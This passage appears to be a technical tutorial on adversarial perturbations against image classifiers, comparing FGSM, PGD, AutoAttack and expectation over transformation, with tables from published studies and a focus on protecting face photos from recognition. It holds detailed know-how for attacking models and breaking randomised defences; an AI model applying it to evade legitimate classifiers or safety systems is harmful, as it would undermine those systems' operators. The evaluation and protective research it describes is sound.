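| ε | Loss FGSM reaches | Highest loss in the square |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 |

Below 1/3, neither gradient entry changes sign anywhere in the square, so one gradient is enough.

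### What the 2017 experiments found

The comparison that made PGD the standard test comes from Mądry and colleagues. They trained a wide residual network, a common design for image classifiers, on CIFAR-10 photos that they had perturbed with 7-step PGD at ε = 8. They then attacked the finished network with full access to it:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
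| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

FGSM lowered the model's accuracy by 31.2 percentage points and 20-step PGD lowered it by 41.5, so a test with FGSM alone would have overstated the model's robust accuracy by at least 10 points. On a robust digit model, accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under the strongest PGD run, so PGD caused more than twice as many errors.

The gap between single-step FGSM and multi-step PGD matters most for models trained to withstand attacks. FGSM alone cut an ordinary digit network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%, so PGD could lower it only slightly further.

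When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times, the final losses were tightly clustered, but the perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the angles between them were close to 90°. Along a straight line between two of these perturbations, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The ball therefore seems to contain many separate perturbations of nearly equal strength.

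### Whether any gradient attack does much better

A first-order attack uses the gradient of the loss but no second derivatives. Mądry and colleagues conjectured from these results that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning that no other first-order attack would find much higher losses, so a model that withstands PGD would withstand them all. They did not rule out isolated perturbations with a much higher loss, but argued that gradient methods would have trouble finding them.

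AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020, provides a good test of this idea. It runs four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds:

- APGD, the version of PGD that sets its own step size, with cross-entropy loss;
- APGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer;
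- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and instead tries up to 5,000 random changes, keeping those that help.

The conjecture held up well on Mądry's CIFAR-10 model, where AutoAttack measured 44.04% robust accuracy, less than two points below the 45.8% from 20-step PGD. On the digit model, AutoAttack measured 88.50%. Square Attack alone lowered accuracy to 88.56%, while both versions of APGD lowered it only to 90.57%. Square Attack was the strongest single attack on eight of the nine digit models that Croce and Hein tested. A model can therefore withstand PGD and still be vulnerable to a simpler attack, though this doesn't contradict the conjecture, which covers only gradient attacks.

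AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy below the developers' reported figures for 48 of 49 defended models, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and more than 30 for 8. The choice of loss explains some of these gaps. One CIFAR-10 model kept 69.62% accuracy against APGD with cross-entropy but only 29.73% against APGD with the targeted DLR loss, even though both attacks are first-order.

The conjecture therefore describes models trained on PGD examples fairly well, but not models in general. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) offers a rule of thumb for models trained on PGD examples. On these models, 40 steps of PGD with a margin loss usually give a robust accuracy about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack does, with much less compute.

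### How robust the best models are now

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the 98 models on RobustBench's list for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. The most robust one classifies 75.28% of perturbed images correctly, about 30 points more than Mądry's model. Its accuracy on unperturbed images is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model.

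That leading model uses MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports that a PGD attack adapted to the technique lowers accuracy further than ordinary 50-step PGD, although the technique still provides a clear improvement. AutoAttack is not adapted in this way, so 75.28% may be a little too high. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the record as 74%, which Bartoldson and colleagues reached by training on 300 million computer-generated images.

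Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however large the models and training sets become, and that reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. In a small study, they estimated that people classify only about 90% of the perturbed images correctly. Attacks on a very robust model sometimes change what the picture appears to show, so the original label no longer fits.

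All these percentages are upper limits, because a failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial image exists. Brau and colleagues describe networks for which this can be proved within a certain distance of an image. These networks are designed to amplify any change to their input by at most a factor K. If the highest class score leads the next by m, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm up to m/(K√2) can change the answer. With K = 1 and a lead of 0.5, for instance, the guaranteed distance is about 0.35.

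### Why training on FGSM examples can fail

Adversarial training runs an attack on every training image in every epoch (one pass through the training set), so using N steps of PGD makes training about N times slower. FGSM would need much less compute, but a model trained on FGSM examples can have no resistance to PGD.

Mądry and colleagues attribute this to label leaking. FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label by a simple, fixed rule, so it produces a narrow range of patterns that can contain clues to the label. The network can learn to use these clues instead of learning to recognise perturbed objects, and it then does well on FGSM examples and badly on others.

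The failure can also be sudden. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this "catastrophic overfitting", where a fairly robust model loses its robustness within a single epoch. Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded one case in a CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM at ε = 8. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to zero, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Anyone watching only the FGSM accuracy would have thought that the model had become twice as robust. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM. Then the network's loss became strongly curved around each image, so a single gradient no longer led to a high loss.

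Wong and colleagues nevertheless argued that FGSM is good enough for training if it begins at a random point of the ε-ball. They trained CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD and 10 restarts:

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image, step 8 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
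| FGSM from a random start, step 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

The best FGSM model matched the 45.8% of Mądry's network, which took more than 80 hours to train. The robustness was real, since AutoAttack later measured 43.21% for a model by Wong and colleagues and 44.04% for Mądry's. But PGD training with the same speed-ups scored more than four points higher, so calling FGSM training "as effective as PGD" is too strong.

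Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random start raised the largest usable budget only from 6 to 9, and at ε = 10 the accuracy under PGD was zero again. They also disputed the explanation that random starts help by making the training examples more varied. A random start leaves many pixel values short of the edge of the ball, so the perturbation is shorter on average, about as long as that of plain FGSM with a step of 7. Training with that plain FGSM gave 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for plain FGSM with a full step of 8. They stopped all three runs before any collapse. The link to perturbation length fits the result for step 16 in the table, since a step of 2ε always carries every value to the edge.

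In another experiment they trained with PGD but moved every finished perturbation to a corner of the ball, where each value has changed by exactly +ε or −ε. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. FGSM perturbations also lie at corners, so PGD's advantage must come from reaching better ones, as in the two-value example, where FGSM reaches (1, 1) and PGD reaches (1, −1).

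*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers a different explanation, that the random start matters because it helps the model recover after a collapse. In that paper, a model trained with plain FGSM stayed robust despite several collapses because training switched to PGD for a few batches of images whenever the model began to overfit. A model trained with random starts alone collapsed for good after about 15,000 batches. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) likewise found that a random start delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70 but did not prevent it. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) supports the curvature explanation, because adding noise to the training images prevented the collapse by making the loss more nearly linear around each image. Under either explanation, a random start reduces the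 risk of collapse but does not eliminate it.

*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) still describes catastrophic overfitting as a frequent failure of single-step training. It lists more than a dozen proposed remedies, including smaller or adaptive steps, stronger noise and extra loss terms that keep the gradient steady. Single-step training does work well in some settings. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) used it to improve planning by fine-tuning models that predict the results of a robot's actions. FGSM gave gains comparable to PGD's with much less computation.

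Someone who trains models this way should check them with PGD throughout training. A protector doesn't have this problem, because they perturb a limited number of photos once and have time for the extra steps.

### When one step does as well

At small budgets, FGSM and PGD often find nearly the same perturbation. Mądry and colleagues observed that the loss is then often close enough to linear for FGSM to be a reasonable attack to train against. How small the budget must be depends on the model's curvature, so the simplest check is to run both attacks on a few dozen images and compare the losses.

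Transfer is the other exception. Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 model with perturbations that they had computed on other networks:

| Model used to compute the perturbation | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The attacked model itself | 56.1% | 50.0% |
| A separately trained copy, also trained on PGD examples | 67.0% | 64.2% |
| A copy trained only on ordinary images | 85.6% | 86.0% |

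With the ordinary copy, FGSM beat PGD by only 40 images in 10,000, and neither attack lowered the model's accuracy much from the 87.3% it had without any attack. With the robust copy, PGD kept a small lead.

An attack that is strong on the surrogate may transfer poorly. When Mądry and colleagues attacked the model directly, thirty steps of PGD with a margin loss cut its accuracy to 46.8%, making the attack almost as strong as the best one. When they computed the same attack on the robust copy, the model kept 78.7% accuracy, and the attack was far weaker than FGSM. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes poor transfer as a general weakness of iterative attacks, which momentum is meant to reduce. Iterative attacks probably transfer poorly because many steps fit the perturbation to details of one network that others do not share. Kurakin and colleagues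 also found that iterative perturbations survive printing and photographing less well than FGSM's.

More steps may therefore not give better protection when the protector has only a surrogate model. The protector can check by comparing FGSM, a short PGD run and a long one on a second model that was not used to compute the perturbation.

### Checks on the strength of an attack

In a white-box test, PGD has every advantage over weaker methods, so some results should never occur. If one does, the attack is probably too weak and the model only looks robust. Most of the checks for such results come from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018).

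| What should happen | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| PGD fools at least as many images as FGSM | Steps too small to reach the edge of the ball, a loop that returns its last image, or a search that gets stuck |
| More steps never lower the best loss | A coding fault, or randomness in the model |
| A larger ε fools more images | A step size that did not grow with ε, or gradient masking |
| A very large ε brings accuracy to zero | A broken attack, or gradients that contain no useful information |
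| PGD beats transferred perturbations and attacks that use no gradients | Gradient masking |
| Random points in the ball do not fool the model on images where PGD failed | Gradient masking, or far too few steps |

Comparing PGD with FGSM takes one extra gradient computation per image. If the evaluator also adds FGSM's result to the candidates from which the loop picks its best image, the final result can't be worse than FGSM's. Recording how often FGSM would have beaten PGD is still useful, because frequent wins mean that the iterative search is failing. FGSM being far weaker than PGD doesn't indicate a problem with the attack, but a model that resists FGSM and collapses under PGD probably has a strongly curved loss, as happens after catastrophic overfitting.

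The check on the number of steps should use the same random start and the same fixed step size for both runs. The first 20 steps of a 100-step run are then identical to a 20-step run, so if the loop keeps its best image, the longer run cannot end with a lower loss. If it does, the code has a bug or the model gives different outputs for the same image. APGD is an exception because its step-size schedule depends on the total number of steps.

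The loss can stop rising even when the attack hasn't found the maximum. In the two-value example, PGD from (0, 0) would still be at 0.3125 after a thousand steps, while the true maximum is 3. Croce and Hein found that fixed-step PGD often levels off at a lower loss than APGD reaches. When the loss levels off, trying new starting points and another step size is better than adding steps.

The test with a very large ε works because the allowed set grows to include every possible image. At ε = 128 on the 0–255 scale, the attack can turn any photo into the same flat grey, so a classifier with ten equally common classes can be right at most 10% of the time. At ε = 255, the attack can produce any image, including real photos of other classes, so accuracy should fall to zero. The step size has to grow with ε. Twenty steps of 2 can change a value by at most 40, so a run with those settings could fail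 this check even on an ordinary model.

Random search needs many samples to be informative. Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 or more points per image, which is practical for only a few images. If random search succeeds on an image where PGD failed, that is strong evidence that the PGD run was weak.

### Gradient masking

Several of these failures point to gradient masking, where a model's gradients are uninformative although adversarial images exist. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference whose developers had claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partly, using attacks that worked around the masking. Mądry's adversarial training was one of the two that did not rely on it. They describe three causes:

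- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, because part of the model has no useful derivative or the arithmetic is unstable.
- **Stochastic gradients** vary from one pass to the next, because the model or its preprocessing is random.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** become too small or too large to use, typically because the model feeds its output back through itself many times.

One defence uses a network that keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which values are kept, so the output jumps and the gradient is a poor guide to where the loss is high. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes this design as intentional masking. The defence's developers reported 52.4% robust accuracy. In Croce and Hein's tests, FAB fooled the model on no additional images, leaving accuracy at the clean level of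 79.28%. APGD with cross-entropy left 39.99%, almost 20 points more than the 20.44% left by Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. Such a gap is a clear warning that the white-box attack is weak.

Sometimes a run is weak only because of the rounding problem with cross-entropy. In another model that Croce and Hein tested, nearly every gradient entry rounded to zero, which made PGD almost useless. Dividing all the scores by a constant before computing the loss makes the gradient usable again without changing any classification, and this was enough to give a much more accurate measurement. Counting the zeros in the gradient before a long run takes a few seconds and catches this problem.

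A smooth loss curve is weaker evidence than it looks. Durgule recorded the full path of PGD for 3,000 images on each of several small clothing classifiers. The loss curves and the agreement between successive gradients looked similar for adversarially trained models with quite different robust accuracies. The number of steps before the first misclassification separated the models better. Recording that number for each image is useful because the final result alone doesn't distinguish a model that fails at the first step from one that fails at the nineteenth.

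An attack can pass every check in the table and still be too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* examines thirteen defences, nearly all of which had been tested by their developers with tailored attacks. Stronger attacks substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen, though no single strategy would have worked on every one. The stronger attacks were usually simpler than the developers' own, and were often little more than ordinary gradient steps with a better-chosen loss.

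## How random transformations enter the loop

The loop so far computes a perturbation for one exact grid of pixel values, but a photo's pixels rarely stay the same for long. Websites resize and recompress the photo, and a face-swap program crops and warps it during training, so the model receives a different picture from the one the attacker optimised. Putting random transformations inside the loop makes the perturbation work on the altered copies too.

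### What a printer and a camera do to a perturbation

Kurakin and colleagues measured the problem by printing adversarial images on an office printer and photographing them with a phone. They perturbed ImageNet photos to fool the classifier Inception v3, using three attacks that did not account for the camera: FGSM, the basic iterative method, and their targeted version of the latter, the least-likely-class method. They photographed the printed sheets by hand in ordinary indoor light, and software then straightened each picture and cropped it to its original size.

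To describe the damage they introduced the destruction rate, which is the share of successful adversarial images that stop working after a transformation:

destruction rate = (images the model gets right when clean, wrong when perturbed, and right again after the transformation) ÷ (images it gets right when clean and wrong when perturbed)

Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 photos correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify 60 of those 80. If it classifies 15 of the 60 correctly again after compression, the destruction rate is 15/60, or 25%. The other 40 photos do not count because the attack did not change a right answer to a wrong one.

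One set of tests used images on which the attack had worked confidently: the model had classified the original correctly and gave the perturbed version a wrong label with a probability of at least 80%. Another set used images chosen at random. Each test had 102 images, and these are the results at ε = 16:

| Attack | Destruction rate, confident successes | Accuracy before printing, random images | Accuracy on the photos, random images | Accuracy on photos of the unperturbed originals |
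|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5.1% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Basic iterative | 60.0% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Least-likely class | 87.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

On random images, printing reversed the three attacks' order of strength. The least-likely-class method went from by far the strongest to the weakest. Photographing an image lowers accuracy somewhat even without an attack, so the fair baseline is photos of the original images. Against that baseline, FGSM still lowered accuracy by 43 percentage points, the basic iterative method by 24 and the least-likely-class method by 11. These gaps are much larger than a difference of a few points, which would mean little with about 100 images per test.

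Kurakin and colleagues attribute the reversal to the subtle patterns that iterative attacks produce over many small steps. These patterns depend on exact pixel values, which printing and photographing disturb. To their surprise, the basic iterative method had a destruction rate of 40.4% on random images but 60.0% on the images where it had worked most confidently. They suggest that the attack reaches high confidence through "subtle co-adaptations" between pixels, which printing and photographing destroy. FGSM's coarser pattern holds up better, but only when it is strong, and at ε = 2 its destruction rate on random images was 61.1%.

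The destruction rate can overstate a perturbation's robustness, because it counts an image as surviving even if the transformation would have made the model misclassify the original too. In the FGSM test on confident successes, the model classified every original correctly before printing but only 81.8% correctly in the photos. Some of the FGSM images that survived were therefore probably misclassified because of the photo process rather than the perturbation. Anyone using this measure should put the unperturbed images through the same transformation.

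Kurakin and colleagues also used a computer to apply simpler changes to 1,000 images. Changing the brightness or contrast stopped fewer than 5% of the successful adversarial images made with FGSM and the basic iterative method from fooling the classifier, and fewer than 20% of those made with the least-likely-class method. Blur, noise and JPEG compression stopped many more, up to 80–90% for the iterative methods, but none of the changes stopped every adversarial image.

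### Maximising the average loss

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, proposed a direct solution called expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker chooses a distribution of transformations, such as all rotations of up to 20° in either direction, and looks for the perturbation with the highest average loss over it:

max over δ in the ε-ball of [ average over t of L(θ, t(x + δ), y) ]

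Here t is one transformation drawn at random. Ordinary PGD is the special case in which t always leaves the image unchanged.

Nobody can compute the loss for every possible rotation, but the loop needs only the gradient of the average, which is easy to estimate. Suppose there are K equally likely transformations, and L₁ to L_K are the losses on the K transformed copies. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so

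∇[ (L₁ + … + L_K) / K ] = (∇L₁ + … + ∇L_K) / K

The gradient of the average is the average of the gradients. This also holds for a continuous range of transformations, as long as the chance of drawing each one does not depend on the image. The attacker can therefore estimate the gradient of the average by drawing a few transformations, computing a gradient for each and averaging those gradients. The estimate is noisy but has no systematic error.

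Each of these gradients has to refer to the pixels of the untransformed image. Backpropagation takes care of this by continuing back through the transformation. If t moves the value at position 7 to position 12, the gradient for position 12 goes back to position 7. (Transformations without a useful derivative, such as the rounding in JPEG compression, need a workaround.)

The loop then becomes:

```
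z = clip(x + random(-eps, eps), 0, 255)      # random start
repeat T times:
    g = 0
    repeat K times:
        t = new random transformation        # fresh draw every time
        g = g + gradient of L(t(z)) with respect to z
    z = z + alpha * sign(g)                  # one step for all K copies
    z = clip(z, x - eps, x + eps)            # project the untransformed image
    z = clip(z, 0, 255)
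return z
```

Dividing g by K would not change its sign, so the code leaves that out. Each step now costs K gradients instead of one.

The projection still compares z with the original x, because z is the picture that the protector will save and people will see. The program keeps the transformed copies only while it computes their gradients. Projecting one of them would make no sense, since moving a sharp edge by one pixel can change some values by 100 or more.

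The loop has to average the gradients before taking the sign. If three copies give gradient entries of 4, −1 and −1 for the same pixel value, their average is positive, so raising the value increases the average loss. Taking the signs first would give 1, −1 and −1, whose average is negative, and the loop would move the value the wrong way.

Choosing the best image from a run takes more care than in ordinary PGD because the loss now varies with the random transformations drawn. The highest loss may come from an unusually favourable draw rather than a better perturbation. A fair comparison uses one fixed set of transformations to score every candidate, separate from those used to compute gradients.

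Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues' own version has no fixed ε. They maximised the average log-probability of a chosen wrong class, minus a penalty:

average over t of [ log P(target class, given t(x′)) − λ · distance between t(x′) and t(x) ]

where x′ is the perturbed image and λ sets the weight of the penalty. They measured the distance in LAB, a colour space in which equal distances look roughly equally different to people. The size of the perturbation is then a result of the optimisation instead of a limit on it. Most later work, including the loop above, keeps the ε-ball and takes over only the averaging.

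### What robustness to transformations costs

An image with two pixel values shows the drawback of averaging. Suppose that changing them by a and b raises the loss by 3a − 2b, that ε = 1, and that a program swaps the two values half the time. After a swap, the loss rises by 3b − 2a instead.

Ordinary PGD uses only the gradient for the unswapped view, (3, −2), so it returns the perturbation (1, −1). EOT averages that gradient with the one for the swapped view, (−2, 3). The average is (0.5, 0.5), so EOT returns (1, 1).

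| Perturbation | Gain in the original order | Gain after a swap | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1), from ordinary PGD | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| (1, 1), from EOT | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The EOT perturbation works in both views, but its gain in each is only a fifth of what ordinary PGD reaches in the original view. To gain 5 in both, it would need a budget of 5 instead of 1. In some cases, no budget is large enough. For example, with weights of 3 and −3, the two gradients cancel, and every perturbation has an average gain of zero.

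A high average doesn't guarantee success in every view either. If the swap happens only 30% of the time, the averaged gradient is (1.5, −0.5), and EOT returns (1, −1) again. Its average gain is 2, better than the 1 from (1, 1), but it improves the model's answer whenever the swap happens. A protector who needs the perturbation to survive a rare kind of processing may therefore prefer another objective. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019), for instance, weights each type of transformation according to how hard it is to attack.

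In *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020) observed the same trade-off with adversarial patches, conspicuous patterns that cover part of a picture. They used EOT to optimise patches over narrower or wider ranges of rotation, then tested them at every angle. Patches optimised over a wider range had "lower peak performance yet higher average performance". They suggest that different parts of a patch compete at particular angles, so a pattern that works at many angles is not the best one at any of them.

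The trade-off also appears in face photos. A face-recognition system first uses a detector to find the face and crop the photo around it, and different detectors crop differently. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, tested LowKey, an attack that protects photos from recognition, with and without random preprocessing in its loss. The version with preprocessing averaged the loss over five crops from different detectors and four random resizings. The table shows the recognition model's similarity score for the perturbed and original photos (lower means better protection) and how often the perturbed photo escaped a match.

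| Detector in the recognition system | Similarity, LowKey | Similarity, with random preprocessing | Success, LowKey | Success, with random preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN, which LowKey had used | −0.58 | −0.17 | 100% | 100% |
| OpenCV | 0.39 | 0.16 | 66% | 90% |

The perturbation became weaker for the detector that LowKey had used, but it had been stronger than necessary there and still succeeded every time. The extra robustness mattered in practice with the OpenCV detector. The test was fairly easy because the attack used the same recognition model as the target system and drew its crops from the same library of detectors.

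### How well EOT works

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues tested EOT on the first 1,000 images of ImageNet's validation set, again with Inception v3 and with a random target class for each image. Each transformation combined five changes:

- scaling by a factor between 0.9 and 1.4;
- rotation by up to 22.5° either way;
- brightening or darkening by up to 5% of the full range;
- random noise with a standard deviation of up to 10% of the range;
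- moving the picture anywhere within the frame.

Each perturbed image was then tested under 1,000 new random transformations. On average, the model assigned the target class to 96.4% of these views. It assigned the correct class to 0.9%, compared with 70.0% for the unperturbed originals.

However, the test transformations came from the same distribution as those in the loop. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues point out that EOT guarantees nothing for transformations outside that distribution. Fendley and colleagues found that patches did far worse when the test included transformations that were not used in the optimisation.

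The distribution of transformations can be approximate. In another experiment, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues treated the rendering of a three-dimensional object as the transformation. The loop changed the object's surface colours while rendering it from random angles, with random lighting and a crude model of camera noise and printing errors. They then had two objects 3D-printed and took 100 photos of each. The classifier labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82 photos and as a turtle in 2. It labelled a baseball as an espresso in 59 and correctly in 10.

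They also report that wider distributions generally need larger perturbations. Making an image robust to rotations of up to 30° takes a smaller change than making it robust to rotation, movement and rescaling together. Three-dimensional objects need even larger changes. In simulation, the average change to an object's surface was about 100 times as large as the change to a flat image, and the attack reached the target class less often, in 83.4% of views. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different methods to choose the penalty weight λ. Still, the increase is consistent with the two-pixel example, where matching the old strength in both views took five times the budget. A protector who adds every conceivable transformation to the loop will get a perturbation that is either weak or visible.

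### Attacking a model that is itself random

Papers put random transformations inside PGD for three different purposes, which are easy to confuse because the code looks almost the same:

- To survive processing, the random draws imitate what will happen to the picture before it reaches the model.
- To attack a randomised model, they imitate random choices that the model itself makes.
- To improve transfer, they need not imitate anything, and serve to stop the perturbation from fitting one surrogate too closely.

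Some defences make the model random, which causes the "stochastic gradients" form of gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used EOT to break two of them. One resizes each image to a random size and pads it randomly with zeros before classification. Its developers had tested it with an attack optimised against a small, fixed set of sizes and positions, and the model still classified 32.8% of the images correctly. They thought attacking a larger set would be computationally impossible. EOT drew new sizes and positions at each step and reduced the accuracy to 0.0% with a budget of about 8 on the 0–255 scale. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten. The fixed set had allowed the perturbation to fit those sizes and positions, which is why the loop above draws new transformations every time.

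The other defence switches off neurons at random inside the network. Its developers had tested it with a single gradient step, computed from one random draw. Averaging ten gradients per step reduced its accuracy to zero at the same budget. Averaging over more samples can strengthen the attack further. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that a randomised defence's accuracy fell steadily as the number of samples per step rose from 5 to 20.

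EOT does not defeat every random model so thoroughly. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, studied purification with a diffusion model, which adds noise to an image and then removes it to get rid of any perturbation. They attacked this defence on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8:

| Attack | Accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| None | 86.0% |
| PGD | 71.9% |
| PGD with EOT | 59.3% |
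| PGD, with the random draws fixed and known in advance | 23.7% |

The best perturbation depended heavily on the draw. Perturbations for two different draws had an average correlation of only 0.08, and the EOT perturbation had a correlation of 0.17 with the best one for a particular draw. As in the two-pixel problem, but on a larger scale, averaging finds a compromise that is far from the best choice for each view. Yuezhang and Wei therefore describe EOT as a kind of transfer attack, because it optimises a perturbation for the average of many random models, and that perturbation is then used against one of them.

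They regard 23.7% as the defence's real robustness, since the rest comes from hiding information from the attacker. But the higher figure is more relevant to a protector, because a misuser who purifies a photo will not reveal the random numbers first. That figure depends on the attack. Yuezhang and Wei cite two earlier evaluations of diffusion purification in which the remaining accuracy was near 46%, one of which used EOT and full gradients.

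### Diverse inputs and transfer to other models

A perturbation can overfit to one surrogate. People who train classifiers reduce overfitting by randomly cropping, resizing or rotating the training images, and Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to attacks in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*. At each step, with probability p, their diverse-input method enlarges the image to a random size and pads it with zeros before computing the gradient; otherwise it uses the unchanged image. They took the resizing and padding from the defence that EOT later broke, and found that perturbations made this way transferred better than those made with rotation or flipping.

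Xie and colleagues name three differences from EOT: their method is for unknown models, it aims to reduce overfitting, and it does not average over several copies at each step. The last difference is smaller than it sounds, because with p = 1 the method is the EOT loop with K = 1. Every step draws a new transformation, so the averaging happens across steps instead of within them.

They computed perturbations on Inception v3 with ε = 15 and p = 0.5, and tested them on 5,000 ImageNet photos. The table gives the share of images that fooled each model:

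| Attack | Inception v3, the surrogate | Inception v4 | Inception v3 after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.6% | 23.5% | 8.0% |
| Basic iterative | 99.9% | 14.8% | 3.3% |
| Diverse inputs | 99.9% | 35.5% | 5.5% |
| Momentum | 99.9% | 36.6% | 8.9% |
| Diverse inputs and momentum | 99.9% | 63.9% | 14.3% |

Adding diverse inputs to the basic method more than doubled its success rate on Inception v4 without lowering it on the surrogate. Adding momentum instead worked about as well, and adding both worked far better than either alone. None of the attacks had much success against the adversarially trained model, where diverse inputs alone did worse than FGSM.

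Transformations can still reduce success on the surrogates, even though the attack on a single surrogate showed no loss. Attacking several models at once leaves less strength to spare, and when Xie and colleagues attacked six together, raising p lowered success on those six but increased it on a seventh. They suggest that networks trained on the same photos have similar boundaries between classes, so a perturbation that still works after small transformations is more likely to push a photo across another network's boundary too, but they had not tested this explanation.

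A much larger comparison supports the method and shows how much others have since improved it. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 transfer attacks and runs them under the same conditions. The attacks below use ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ε = 16 and 10 steps. The averages cover 13 models and defences, including the surrogate.

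| Attack | Average success |
|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 27.7% |
| FGSM | 30.3% |
| Momentum | 38.3% |
| Momentum with diverse inputs, one copy per step | 49.6% |
| The same idea, averaged over several copies per step (DEM) | 68.1% |
| Best transformation-based attack (OPS) | 91.2% |

Wang and colleagues say that using several copies helps because random transformations make the gradient noisy and averaging reduces the noise, which is also the reasoning behind EOT. In their comparison, several newer attacks did worse than DEM, and they attribute this partly to unfair comparisons in the original papers. All the models are ImageNet classifiers and the budget is twice the usual 8, so a protector should not expect the same success rates on face models.

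Some transformations that help transfer do not resemble real processing. One successful method, which averaged 74.0%, cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them, which no website does to a photo. A protector usually needs the perturbation both to survive processing and to transfer, and can use realistic and artificial transformations in the same loop. But the artificial ones take up part of the same limited budget, so it is worth checking on a second model that they improve transfer enough to justify the loss of strength.

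## Choosing the transformations, the samples per step and the gradient path

Adding random transformations to PGD means choosing which transformations to draw, how many to draw at each step, and how to carry the gradient back through them. A poor choice weakens the perturbation without causing an error message. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from attacks on classifiers that randomly transform their own input as a defence. Someone protecting a face photo has much the same problem, except that a website or the misuser's software applies the transformations.

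### Which transformations to include

It is best to choose transformations that match what will happen to the photo. A website shrinks and recompresses it. A face program then detects the face, rotates and scales it so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions (alignment), crops it, and resizes the crop to the model's input size. Face-swap training adds warping. The loop should apply these changes in the same order, because compressing a photo before shrinking it has a different effect from compressing it afterwards.

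A face detector chooses among many candidate boxes, and that choice has no useful gradient. The protector can avoid this problem by running the detector once on the original photo, storing the crop's coordinates, and then shifting, rotating and scaling the crop slightly at random in each step. Comparing the crops that several detectors produce on a few photos gives a realistic range for these changes. Uploading a photo to a website and downloading it again shows how much the site shrinks and compresses it.

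Shrinking a photo can by itself remove most of a perturbation. Suppose a site averages each block of 4 by 4 pixels into one. If the 16 changes in a block are independent, each +8 or −8, their average is typically about 2 in size. An attack loop that includes the shrinking can change all 16 pixels in the same direction, which keeps the average change at 8.

With its default settings, PyTorch's bilinear resizing reads only 4 of the 16 pixels in each block. The other 12 get no gradient, so the loop never changes them. If another program then averages all 16 pixels, a change of 8 in each of the 4 that the loop does change shifts the average by only 2. Turning on PyTorch's antialiasing option makes the resizing use every pixel.

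The range of each transformation determines which patterns can work. Suppose a model's loss rises when vertical stripes in the perturbation line up with a fixed pattern in the frame. Shifting the photo by s pixels multiplies the effect of stripes that repeat every P pixels by cos(360° × s/P). If every whole-pixel shift in the range is equally likely, the average effect is:

| Random shifts in the loop | Stripes repeating every 8 pixels | Stripes repeating every 32 pixels |
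|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
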